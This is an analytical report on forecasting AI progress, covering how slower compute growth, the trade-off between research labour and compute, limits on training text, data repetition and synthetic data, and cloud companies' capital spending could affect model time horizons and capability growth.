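Since γ and λ/β are constants, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and, in an appendix, take λ/β to be 0.95. If compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year, the horizon grows by 0.62 OOM a year and doubles about every six months. With compute growth of 0.35 OOM a year, it doubles about every twelve months.

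The inference that γ is constant is based on the steady growth of both OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons up to 2025. If each tenfold increase in compute had brought a smaller gain than the last, growth in time horizons would have slowed while compute kept growing steadily. But both trends would also have been steady if algorithms had improved at a steady rate for reasons unrelated to compute. The model's causal link from compute growth to algorithmic improvement is therefore an assumption.

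### Tests on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for models that share the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other tests. For Llama they also measured some directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

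The analysis fitted a single slope to 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and test. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for those starting levels. The largest models did somewhat worse than the line predicted, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which is too little for the largest. Replacing each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same prediction error raised the share explained to 94.9%.

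This is decent evidence for the link from training compute to time horizon, though it comes from only two families. It isn't evidence that research compute drives algorithmic progress, because the algorithms are the same within each family. The paper acknowledges that other models with a constant γ would pass the same test.

The data also fit slightly better (an R² of 0.972) if the gains from compute shrink as compute grows. In that case, a slowdown in compute growth would delay reaching a one-week horizon by seven years rather than two.

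### The forecast delay

OpenAI projected that its compute spending would grow at roughly its old pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards, according to a September 2025 report in The Information. Whitfill and colleagues put this path into their model and assumed that the number of operations a dollar buys would keep increasing as before. In the model, AI completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute growth doesn't slow. It reaches 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than on the simple trend.

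Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Suppose the horizon doubles every six months before the slowdown and every twelve months after it. A milestone two doublings beyond the slowdown arrives one year late, and one six doublings beyond it arrives three years late. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so it needs more doublings to reach the same length.

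The dates already look too late. Models reached a time horizon of about a working week in late 2026, and a working month is two doublings longer. They would reach that by mid-2027 at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, or by early 2028 at the earlier doubling time of seven months.

The recent acceleration also partly tests the model. The horizon grew by about 0.9 orders of magnitude (OOM) over the past year, compared with 0.52 OOM a year from 2019 to 2025. If the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, compute growth must have sped up by the same ratio. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Together with the falling price per operation, that implies compute growth of about 0.65 OOM. Anthropic's spending since 2023 implies compute growth of about 0.8 OOM a year.

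OpenAI's compute had previously grown about as fast as its models' horizons, so these rates could explain between a third and three quarters of the acceleration. The calculation is very rough because the spending figures include compute for serving customers. The rest could come from better training methods or from AI's own contribution to research, which the model excludes.

Compute growth hasn't slowed yet. It could plausibly slow in later years, because leading labs can't keep taking a larger share of the world's chips forever. Epoch AI argues that once their share stops growing, scaling would require total construction to accelerate, when capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

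### Adding researchers to the model

Whitfill and colleagues assume that research compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, so a million extra researchers would add nothing to it. They acknowledge that this rules out an acceleration driven by AI labour. They consider the assumption plausible and convenient, and say their forecast applies only until such an acceleration begins.

An appendix adds human researchers to the model. Research input becomes the product of compute and labour, each raised to a power, with the powers adding to 1 (an elasticity of substitution of 1). If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6× a year, halving compute growth lowers the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. If hiring slows along with chip purchases, the reduction is 50% again.

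The appendix uses a weight of 0.67 for labour and 0.33 for compute, but in the estimate it cites, 0.67 is the weight for compute. If the weights are swapped and compute grew by 0.7 OOM a year before the slowdown, the reduction is about 47%, so the error makes little difference to the result for human staff.

The choice of weights matters much more if AI adds to research labour. Suppose AI makes effective research labour grow tenfold a year just as compute growth halves. Growth in the time horizon would not slow with the published weights, but would fall by about 27% with the weights swapped. Both results assume an elasticity of exactly 1, which nobody has established.

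### Can labour replace research compute?

Researchers short of chips can choose and design experiments more carefully, or test ideas on smaller models. The main dispute is over how far these methods can make up for scarce compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024.

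Their method measures how labs respond to prices. If a lab can easily replace researchers with compute, it should buy much more compute per researcher when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity of substitution is the slope of that response on logarithmic scales. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated it at 2.58, which would make compute and labour good substitutes.

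Whitfill and Wu then redefined the compute input as the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. They did this because, if new methods need testing at close to the size of the largest models, experiments grow as those models grow. The estimated elasticity became −0.10. Their model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

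The same history can make compute and researchers look like substitutes or complements, depending on whether compute is measured in total or in frontier-sized experiments. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and research compute per researcher rises a hundredfold. The slope is 2, so the inputs look like substitutes. But if the largest training runs have grown a thousandfold, a frontier-sized experiment now costs a hundred times more relative to wages, and each researcher can run only a tenth as many. Measured this way, the slope is 0.5, and the inputs look like complements.

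| Data used | Elasticity, counting operations | Elasticity, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, so it would make compute and labour complements under both definitions. The apparent evidence for substitution therefore depends on how they priced compute.

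The estimates near zero have a different weakness. Labs rarely publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute. This means that the number of frontier experiments each lab could run is the same every year. The estimates can therefore reflect only changes in headcount, although they are meant to measure how labs trade researchers against experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimates badly wrong.

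Barnett's catalogue of innovations suggests that the truth is somewhere in between. Barnett found that the compute researchers used to develop a new method, where it wasn't negligible, grew about 2.5× a year. That is slower than the 5× growth of the largest training runs, but much faster than the zero growth that the first definition implies. Some of the growth may have happened only because researchers had more chips available.

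Software progress could also accelerate greatly even if compute and research labour are complements. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) calculates that, with an elasticity of about 0.83, unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress about 30-fold before the shortage of compute stopped any further gain. The limit was only twofold in the earlier example, which used an elasticity of 0.5. Forecasts could therefore still vary widely even if research firmly established that the elasticity is below 1.

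### How labs divide their compute

Experiments seem to take far more compute than Whitfill and Wu assumed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. OpenAI's accounts separated "training" from "research" with no explanation of the difference, so Epoch AI added the two and estimated the cost of the final training runs from the models that OpenAI released. Those runs took about a tenth of the total. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, models OpenAI never released and other development work.

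Two Chinese companies that went public in January 2026 show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at 22.6% of R&D compute spending for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

The share of compute used for final training runs also changes over time. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Using final training runs to measure total compute would therefore have shown a decline despite this growth.

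This flexibility could hide a slowdown for a while. If a lab's total compute stopped growing, it could raise the share used for final training runs from 10% to 50%. Those runs would be five times larger, which is a normal year's growth, but everything else would have 44% less compute. The lab could do this only once, and new methods would probably arrive more slowly afterwards.

The division of compute is also hard to reconcile with the compute-slowdown model. With λ/β at 0.95, a lab in that model would gain most by splitting its compute about equally between training and research. If labs use nine times as much compute outside the final training runs as in them, either that compute has benefits the model leaves out, such as synthetic data, or the labs divide their compute badly.

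### AI systems that do AI research

By 2026 AI systems were doing a substantial amount of research work at the leading labs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects the evidence:

- Technical workers whom METR surveyed said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times with the model Claude Mythos Preview.
- Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
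- In a comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, while Claude models from 2025 had managed 50%.
- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Self-reports may overstate the effect, and lines of code are a poor measure of progress. But METR's finding that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic suggests the effect is real. The labs also plan around it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share-offering filing as putting self-improving AI at the core of its business plan.

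AI systems that do research still need chips, however. OpenAI's 100-fold increase was in a share of its research compute, so the share left for other work shrank. In a chip shortage, labs would have to choose between running more of these systems and running more of the systems' experiments.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates what it would take for AI labour to keep progress accelerating with no growth in compute at all. Each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, would have to raise research output by at least 15%. Scores rose by 16 points from early 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8. Even if the reported fourfold gain in productivity were entirely real, it would amount to only about 9% per point.

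That conclusion depends heavily on the pace of algorithmic progress. The 15% threshold assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow threefold a year. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's recent estimate suggests, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7%, which the 9% would exceed. But the 9% is deliberately generous, and it measures help with engineers' tasks, which raises total research output by less because research also depends on experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise concludes that the gains haven't reached the threshold but are probably approaching it.

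Some evidence also suggests that extra AI labour quickly stops helping. METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run on one task, and newer models may keep making progress for longer.

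### Does scarcity encourage efficiency?

The opposite prediction is that a shortage of compute would speed up the search for efficient methods, because each saving would be worth more. There is a precedent in energy, where the economist David Popp found that higher prices directed inventors towards energy-saving technologies (summarised in Choo, 2026, *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms*).

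A compute shortage would reduce the total effective effort in AI research, but it would also lead researchers to devote a larger share of that effort to saving compute. Suppose they initially devote 50 of 100 units of effort to saving compute. If a chip shortage cuts total effective effort by 30% and the share devoted to saving compute rises to 80%, the effort spent on it rises to 56 units. If the share rises only to 65%, that effort falls to about 46 units. Evidence that researchers have shifted toward saving compute is therefore not enough to show that efficiency will improve faster.

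Most of the evidence concerns the direction of research rather than its speed. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese research then shifted, relative to American research, towards methods that need less compute. These included compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them by changing only a few of their parameters. Most of these methods reduce the compute needed to use or adapt a finished model, so the shift is weak evidence about the compute needed to train a leading one. The study also doesn't show that the controls caused the shift.

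*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that hardware limits forced Chinese developers to pioneer efficient approaches, and points to the most popular example, DeepSeek, which succeeded with the weaker H800 chip. But nobody knows what DeepSeek would have invented with more chips. The same article cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. That supports the general idea that constraints can spur innovation, but chipmakers face different problems from AI developers who are short of chips.

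Chinese labs can also become more efficient by learning from others. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. A lab that copies methods or data from frontier labs may improve quickly during a compute shortage even if scarcity hasn't made its own researchers more inventive. Frontier labs facing the same shortage would have nobody ahead of them to copy.

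Scarce compute may slow algorithmic research because the improvements that help most in large models also take the most compute to find and check, according to Josephson, who described research at the University of Chicago for Epoch AI. Researchers could look for other improvements, but those might be less valuable.

Barnett's figures suggest that labs could still run most experiments during a moderate compute shortage. Barnett projects that, if past growth continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100 chips, which is 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train frontier models in 2025. Barnett also expects that researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. But the catalogue covers only published successes. It leaves out the compute used in failed experiments, and a lab with fewer chips has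 less compute to spare for them.

The evidence that slower compute growth changes the direction of algorithmic research is much stronger than the evidence that it speeds research up. A slowdown in compute growth will probably slow algorithmic research by less than the proportional model implies, but there is little reason to expect research to speed up.

### An observation that would separate the two predictions

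The most informative case would be a lab whose compute growth halves for an outside reason, such as a new export rule, while growth at similar labs doesn't slow. Researchers would compare how fast the labs' own algorithms improve at a fixed amount of training compute, which would exclude gains from larger training runs.

Suppose efficiency was improving tenfold a year at every lab before the restriction. If research depends entirely on compute, the restricted lab's rate should fall to about 3.2× a year once its research has adjusted. If scarcity leads the lab to do enough extra work on efficiency, the rate should stay at 10× or rise. Over two years at these rates, the lab's efficiency would improve by a factor of about 10 in the first case and at least 100 in the second.

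*The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates of algorithmic progress from 3× to 60× a year, a range too wide to detect this effect. To detect it, researchers would need to retrain each lab's methods at the same scale and on the same data, and separate new inventions from copied ones. They would also need to know how much AI labour each lab used, since that could offset a compute shortage without any change in research direction.

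Labs could learn more quickly from their own experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or using AI labour to make such a trial cheaper. Its cheapest proposal is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling is probably too small a change for a survey, though. With equal weights, doubling labour raises research input by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, a difference few managers could detect. Ten times the labour raises research input to 1.8 times its original level in the first case and 4.3 times in the second. A trial that gave some teams ten times as much AI labour, with the same compute for experiments, would therefore be much more informative. Sarma and colleagues call the degree to which AI speeds up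 AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, and note that the labs are best placed to track it.

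## Can more compute or better algorithms make up for scarce data?

A larger training run needs more data as well as more chips, and the supply of human text grows much more slowly than compute. Forecasts that multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency leave out this limit. The more new text developers can replace with spare compute or better methods, the less this omission matters.

### What compute is worth when data is capped

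Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models and fitted a formula for their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more tokens.

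Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the software behind the original coefficients had stopped before reaching the best fit. Their re-estimated formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

With 10^26 FLOP, this formula gives the lowest loss for a model with about 1 trillion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens. The table shows what happens if compute grows tenfold.

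| Case | Parameters | Tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.0 trillion | 16 trillion | 1.880 |
| 10^27 FLOP, data free to grow | 3.3 trillion | 50 trillion | 1.859 |
| 10^27 FLOP, data capped | 10 trillion | 16 trillion | 1.862 |

The losses look close because 1.817 of each is irreducible, but the cap's effect looks larger when measured in compute. With ten times the original compute, the capped run only matches an uncapped run with 6.4 times the original compute. Under the cap, a hundredfold increase is equivalent to an uncapped increase of 19× and a thousandfold increase to one of 34×. The limit is 56×, however much compute is added. The 2022 coefficients give similar results (6.3× for a tenfold increase and at most 51×).

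These multiples are the same wherever the cap binds, provided the developer was dividing compute optimally until then. To avoid the penalty, the developer has to increase data 3.1-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year, data has to grow by 0.34 OOM, or 2.2×, each year.

The formula probably understates the penalty. It adds the terms for size and data, which implies that extra data helps a large model exactly as much as a small one. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five model sizes and four amounts of text, and found that a shortage of data hurt large models more. The researchers fitted a formula in which the effect of data depends on model size, then used it to predict results for the largest amount of text. Their formula's typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the additive formula.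 *Skaling* (2026) also found that a formula linking size and data extrapolated better in most cases.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the additive formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the runs used to fit it and the run it predicts grows. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses thousands of times more compute than the runs Hoffmann and colleagues fitted.

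### How much text there is

The best-known estimate of the supply of training text comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), which was revised in 2024. The revised estimate for the indexed web is about 510 trillion tokens of text, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of web text remains after removing duplicates and text too poor to train on, but developers can train on the same text more than once, which multiplies the supply by up to five in the revised estimate. After both adjustments, Epoch AI puts the effective stock at around 300 trillion tokens (90% interval 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion).

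Training datasets had been growing 2.4× a year (0.38 orders of magnitude), while the stock of text grows by between 0% and 10% a year. On these trends, a single training run would use the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. That run would use about 5×10^28 FLOP, a hundred times as much as the largest known run. The date moves about a year earlier if developers "overtrain" by training a smaller model on more text so that it costs less to use.

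The 2022 version of the paper projected that high-quality text would run out by 2026. Fortune (2024) reported that the projection had changed to a range of two to eight years, and that researchers had meanwhile found ways to make better use of existing data. Progress in algorithms had therefore already undermined the 2026 date.

Some kinds of text are much scarcer than the total suggests. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content. If the same share applies to tokens, Chinese accounts for under 7 trillion of the 510 trillion, before any filtering. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also lists good code, mathematical text and medical data as scarce. A model can learn some of what it needs from other languages and subjects, but a forecast of AI capability in medicine may still need a separate estimate of the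 supply of medical data.

Developers could also look for more human data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that every image and video on the web would add the equivalent of about 1,650 trillion tokens. That would roughly quadruple the raw stock, enough for less than two years of growth in datasets. Private messages and closed platforms would add about another year and a half, but using them would violate people's privacy. Developers could even pay people to write new text, but they would get very little data for the money. Ten million people typing all day would write 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

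### Repeating the data

The simplest way to get more from a fixed collection of text is to train on it several times. Each pass, called an epoch, takes as much compute as the one before, so as compute grows, developers can make more passes over the same text.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to measure how well this works. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that saw 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion different tokens once. They fitted a formula in which each repetition is worth less than the last:

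effective tokens = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))],

where U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass. Four epochs are worth 3.7 times the unique data, and sixteen are worth 10.5 times. No number of epochs is worth more than 16 times.

In the earlier example, repeating the 16 trillion tokens about three times would make a tenfold increase in compute worth about 9.5×, up from 6.4×. The 9.5× figure is slightly too high because it leaves out a discount that the paper applies to models that are large for their data. Still, it suggests that repetition removes most of the penalty at first.

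A more recent study, *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026), is less encouraging about heavy repetition. It directly compared training on repeated text with training on new text. Tokens in a second epoch were worth 87% to 102% as much as new ones. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones after about four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter.

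When the amount of text was fixed, the best number of epochs also fell as models got larger, from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Too much repetition can make a model worse, which Muennighoff and colleagues' formula doesn't allow for. In about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check, the loss ended up higher than after a single pass over the same text.

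They calculate that a developer with a fixed supply of text should increase model size and epochs together, each roughly in proportion to the square root of compute. The loss stops improving at five or six epochs, which corresponds to about 30 times as much compute as a single epoch, or about two years of growth at the current rate. Beyond that point, their fitted formula predicts that more compute makes the model worse.

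These limits come from small models and one training recipe, so they may not hold for leading models. Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of the data stock already includes the gains from repetition, so a forecaster who uses their date can't add those gains again.

### Spending more compute on each token

Repeating data fails because of overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training text that don't carry over to new text. Better training methods can reduce overfitting.

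Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get with 200 million tokens of training data and no limit on compute. With the standard recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers then increased weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's weights small, to as much as 30 times its usual value. With this change, performance kept improving as models got larger. The largest model was as good as the standard recipe would have been with 2.09 times the data.

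The researchers next combined separately trained models into an ensemble by averaging their predictions. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each had the same effect as 3.75 times as much data. By extrapolation, the researchers estimated that an unlimited number of models of unlimited size would have the same effect as 5.17 times as much data. An ensemble takes more compute to run than a single model, but the researchers trained one small model on text generated by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

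These gains come from two trends, better algorithms and more compute. Stronger weight decay adds almost no compute to a given run, so it counts as algorithmic progress. Ensembles need a lot of compute. If each of the five models trained for 16 epochs, as the paper's rule of thumb implies, training them all took about 1.3×10^20 FLOP. That is roughly 11,000 times as much as one pass over the same text with a model of the size Hoffmann and colleagues recommend.

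Some of that compute only matches what the standard recipe achieves with its own large models and repeated data, so 11,000 overstates the compute needed for the extra 3.75×. But training compute takes nearly six years to grow by four orders of magnitude. Leading developers could have enough compute for a small ensemble much sooner than for the full 11,000-fold increase.

The same methods also helped when the researchers gave further training on mathematics to Llama 3.2 3B, a larger model that had already learned from a lot of text. An ensemble of eight models that used 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, while a single model trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. Slightly over half of the improvement on 4 billion tokens came from using smaller training batches and repeating the data, which need far less compute than an ensemble.

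Later work has gotten even more out of small datasets. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens. Xu and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and on the same text with random words hidden. With strong weight decay already in use, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times the data.

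Gains like these are easy to overstate if the comparison model is poorly trained. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) argued for diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, over models that predict the next word. Xu and colleagues reproduced the advantage at 257 million parameters, with a loss of 3.60 for diffusion and 3.88 for the next-word model. With strong weight decay for both, the losses were 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for the next-word model, so most of the apparent advantage had come from using too little weight decay in the next-word model.

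Kim and colleagues repeated their 2025 experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and predict that the gains will persist with more data. The prediction is plausible, but it has not been tested at anything close to the scale of the effective stock of human text, which is nearly 200,000 times larger than the largest dataset they used.

### Generating data with models

Developers can also have models write the training data, and models can produce plenty of it. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models produced 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. But it's unclear whether a model can learn anything new from such text.

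In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite web documents in the style of an encyclopedia, then trained a 300-million-parameter model on a mix of the rewrites and the originals. With 32 versions of each document, the rewriting was as useful as having 1.48 times as much real data, and further versions seemed unlikely to help much. Joining all the versions of a document into one long "megadoc" raised this to 1.64 times. Inserting explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next raised it to 1.80 times, and the gains showed less sign of levelling off.

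Generating this text takes compute, but it also depends on the data used to train the model that wrote it. The small model was trained on 200 million real tokens, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion. Some of the gain could therefore come from knowledge that Llama had learned from other data, and a leading developer has no stronger model to draw on.

The researchers give reasons to think the gain doesn't come only from copying. A student model five times larger, and so closer in ability to the model that rewrote the text, gained more from the rewritten text. In the 2025 experiments, a model trained on a mixture of real text and text from an identical earlier model also did better than that earlier model. But this method seems to work only once. Large ensembles of models trained this way did no better than ordinary ensembles.

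Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is less prone to the copying problem, because the program that checks the model's answers provides new information. Epoch AI argues that this could let training compute keep growing even if human-provided data grows much more slowly.

The compute a model needs to produce a correct solution to learn from depends on how capable it already is. If 1% of its attempts at a problem succeed, it needs about 100 attempts to produce one correct solution. If half succeed, it needs two, which takes a fiftieth of the compute. If none succeed, no amount of compute produces a correct solution. Greater capability therefore increases the supply of data, which further increases capability. Davidson's model and *GATE* don't include this loop.

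The clearest successes are in games and mathematics. Villalobos and colleagues point to AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry, which learned only from generated geometry problems. But unlike the experiments with ensembles, neither these results nor the later gains from reasoning models show how much human text a given amount of compute can replace.

The evidence is weaker for writing, judgment and other work without a reliable checker. Models that train repeatedly on their own output can lose the variety of human text and get worse, although mixing in human text reduces the problem. Forecasters could reasonably assume that data won't limit progress in coding but may run short elsewhere.

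### A fixed date or a supply that stretches

A capability forecast is probably much too pessimistic if it assumes that data will run out in 2028 and that progress from larger training runs will then stop. However, 2028 may be about right for the year in which developers have to change their methods.

A method that extracts more training value from existing text would delay the date when the supply runs out. Datasets are growing by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, so doubling the useful supply would delay that date by about ten months, and increasing it fivefold would delay it by 1.8 years. If the 1.80× gain from rewritten documents held for leading models, the delay would be about eight months.

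Steady improvement in data efficiency would matter more than any single method. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest known training run would need about 41 trillion tokens, roughly a tenth of the stock of text that Villalobos and colleagues project for 2028. Growing by 0.38 OOM a year, datasets would reach the size of that stock in 2.6 years. If better methods also cut the data needed by 0.2 OOM (1.6×) a year, that would take 5.6 years. If they cut it by 0.38 OOM a year or more, the text would never run out. Villalobos and colleagues think data efficiency may be improving fast enough to compensate, but they don't know how much of measured algorithmic progress comes from needing less data.

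Larger models keep improving for a while after the text runs out. The table applies the re-estimated loss formula to the years after that point, with training compute still growing by 0.7 OOM a year. Each entry is the growth in compute that would produce the same improvement if data were unlimited.

| Assumption | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stops when text runs out | 0 OOM | 0 OOM |
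| Data stays capped | 1.0 OOM | 1.5 OOM |
| New methods double the useful data | 1.3 OOM | 2.0 OOM |
| Data never limits training | 1.4 OOM | 2.8 OOM |

Over two years, a hard cap on data causes a loss of only about 0.4 OOM, which is small compared with the uncertainty in algorithmic efficiency. Over four years, the loss is 1.3 OOM, enough to change a forecast noticeably. The true loss is probably larger, because the formula understates how much a data shortage hurts large models. It is therefore reasonable to ignore data limits in a forecast to 2028, but much less so in one to 2035.

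The date when text runs out also depends on how fast compute grows. If growth in training compute halves to 0.35 OOM a year, a developer who divides compute optimally between model size and data needs only 0.17 OOM more data each year, and the remaining 1 OOM of text lasts nearly six years instead of three. A forecaster who lowers an estimate for a chip shortage and again for a data shortage in 2028 would therefore count part of the slowdown twice.

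## How capability, revenue and investment affect one another

Training compute has grown fivefold a year mostly because developers have spent more on it, and their spending depends partly on what earlier models could do. A better model attracts paying customers and leads investors to expect more customers. Developers use the revenue and investment to buy chips and data centres for training the next model. A forecaster who simply extrapolates the growth of spending assumes that this loop will continue as it has.

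### From better models to more chips

Cloud companies, which rent out computing and sell access to AI models, have grown quickly as the models improved. The table covers the third quarter of 2026, with results from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, and spending plans from Fitzgerald (2026), *Follow the CAPEX*. Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. Free cash flow is the cash left from a company's operations after capital spending.

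| Company | Cloud revenue | Growth in a year | Free cash flow | Capital spending planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $46.0 billion | 39% | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Microsoft | $33.2 billion | 48% | $18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $30.7 billion | 103% | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | – | – | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |

Demand for the models themselves has grown even faster. The 500 largest customers of Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, spent nearly seven times as much on it as a year earlier. But better models don't explain all of the growth in the table. Part of Google's growth came from selling its own AI chips, and many cloud customers rent computing for work that doesn't involve AI.

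Capital spending has grown faster than cloud revenue. The three cloud businesses together took in about $110 billion in the quarter, 56% more than a year before, while Fitzgerald puts the four companies' capital spending at over $210 billion, up 84%. Quarterly revenue therefore rose by about $39 billion and capital spending by about $96 billion. A data centre earns money for years, so revenue and spending needn't match in any one quarter, but the companies are building largely for customers they expect to have later.

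Turning money into compute also takes time. In October 2025, Nscale, an AI data-centre builder, announced a Texas campus with about 104,000 Nvidia chips and planned to open it in phases from the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026). An optional expansion almost three times as large would have started in late 2027.

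Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their plans for this year imply that spending is growing by about 1.7× a year. Chip performance per dollar improves by 1.49× a year, so the computing power they buy would grow by 2.5× a year. Epoch AI projects similar growth, 2.3× a year, for the world's stock of leading AI chips.

### Where the money comes from

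The four companies' combined free cash flow was about −$26 billion, so their operations produced enough cash to cover at most about seven-eighths of their capital spending. Much of that cash came from advertising, software and retail, so an advertising slump could slow compute growth even if AI models kept improving. Meta's AI mainly makes its advertising more effective, which makes its revenue from AI hard to separate from the rest of its revenue.

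Companies are borrowing and selling new shares to cover capital spending that exceeds their operating cash flow. Alphabet's capital spending equalled 121% of its operating cash flow, and it sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). S&P Global Ratings expects cash flow at six of the largest builders to stay negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only around 2029, 王 reports.

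AI labs rely on investors' expectations of future revenue. Epoch AI found that the labs' revenue was tripling each year, while the cost of training grows 3.5× a year. If both rates lasted four more years, training's share of revenue would be 1.85 times what it is now. Investors would have to cover any shortfall.

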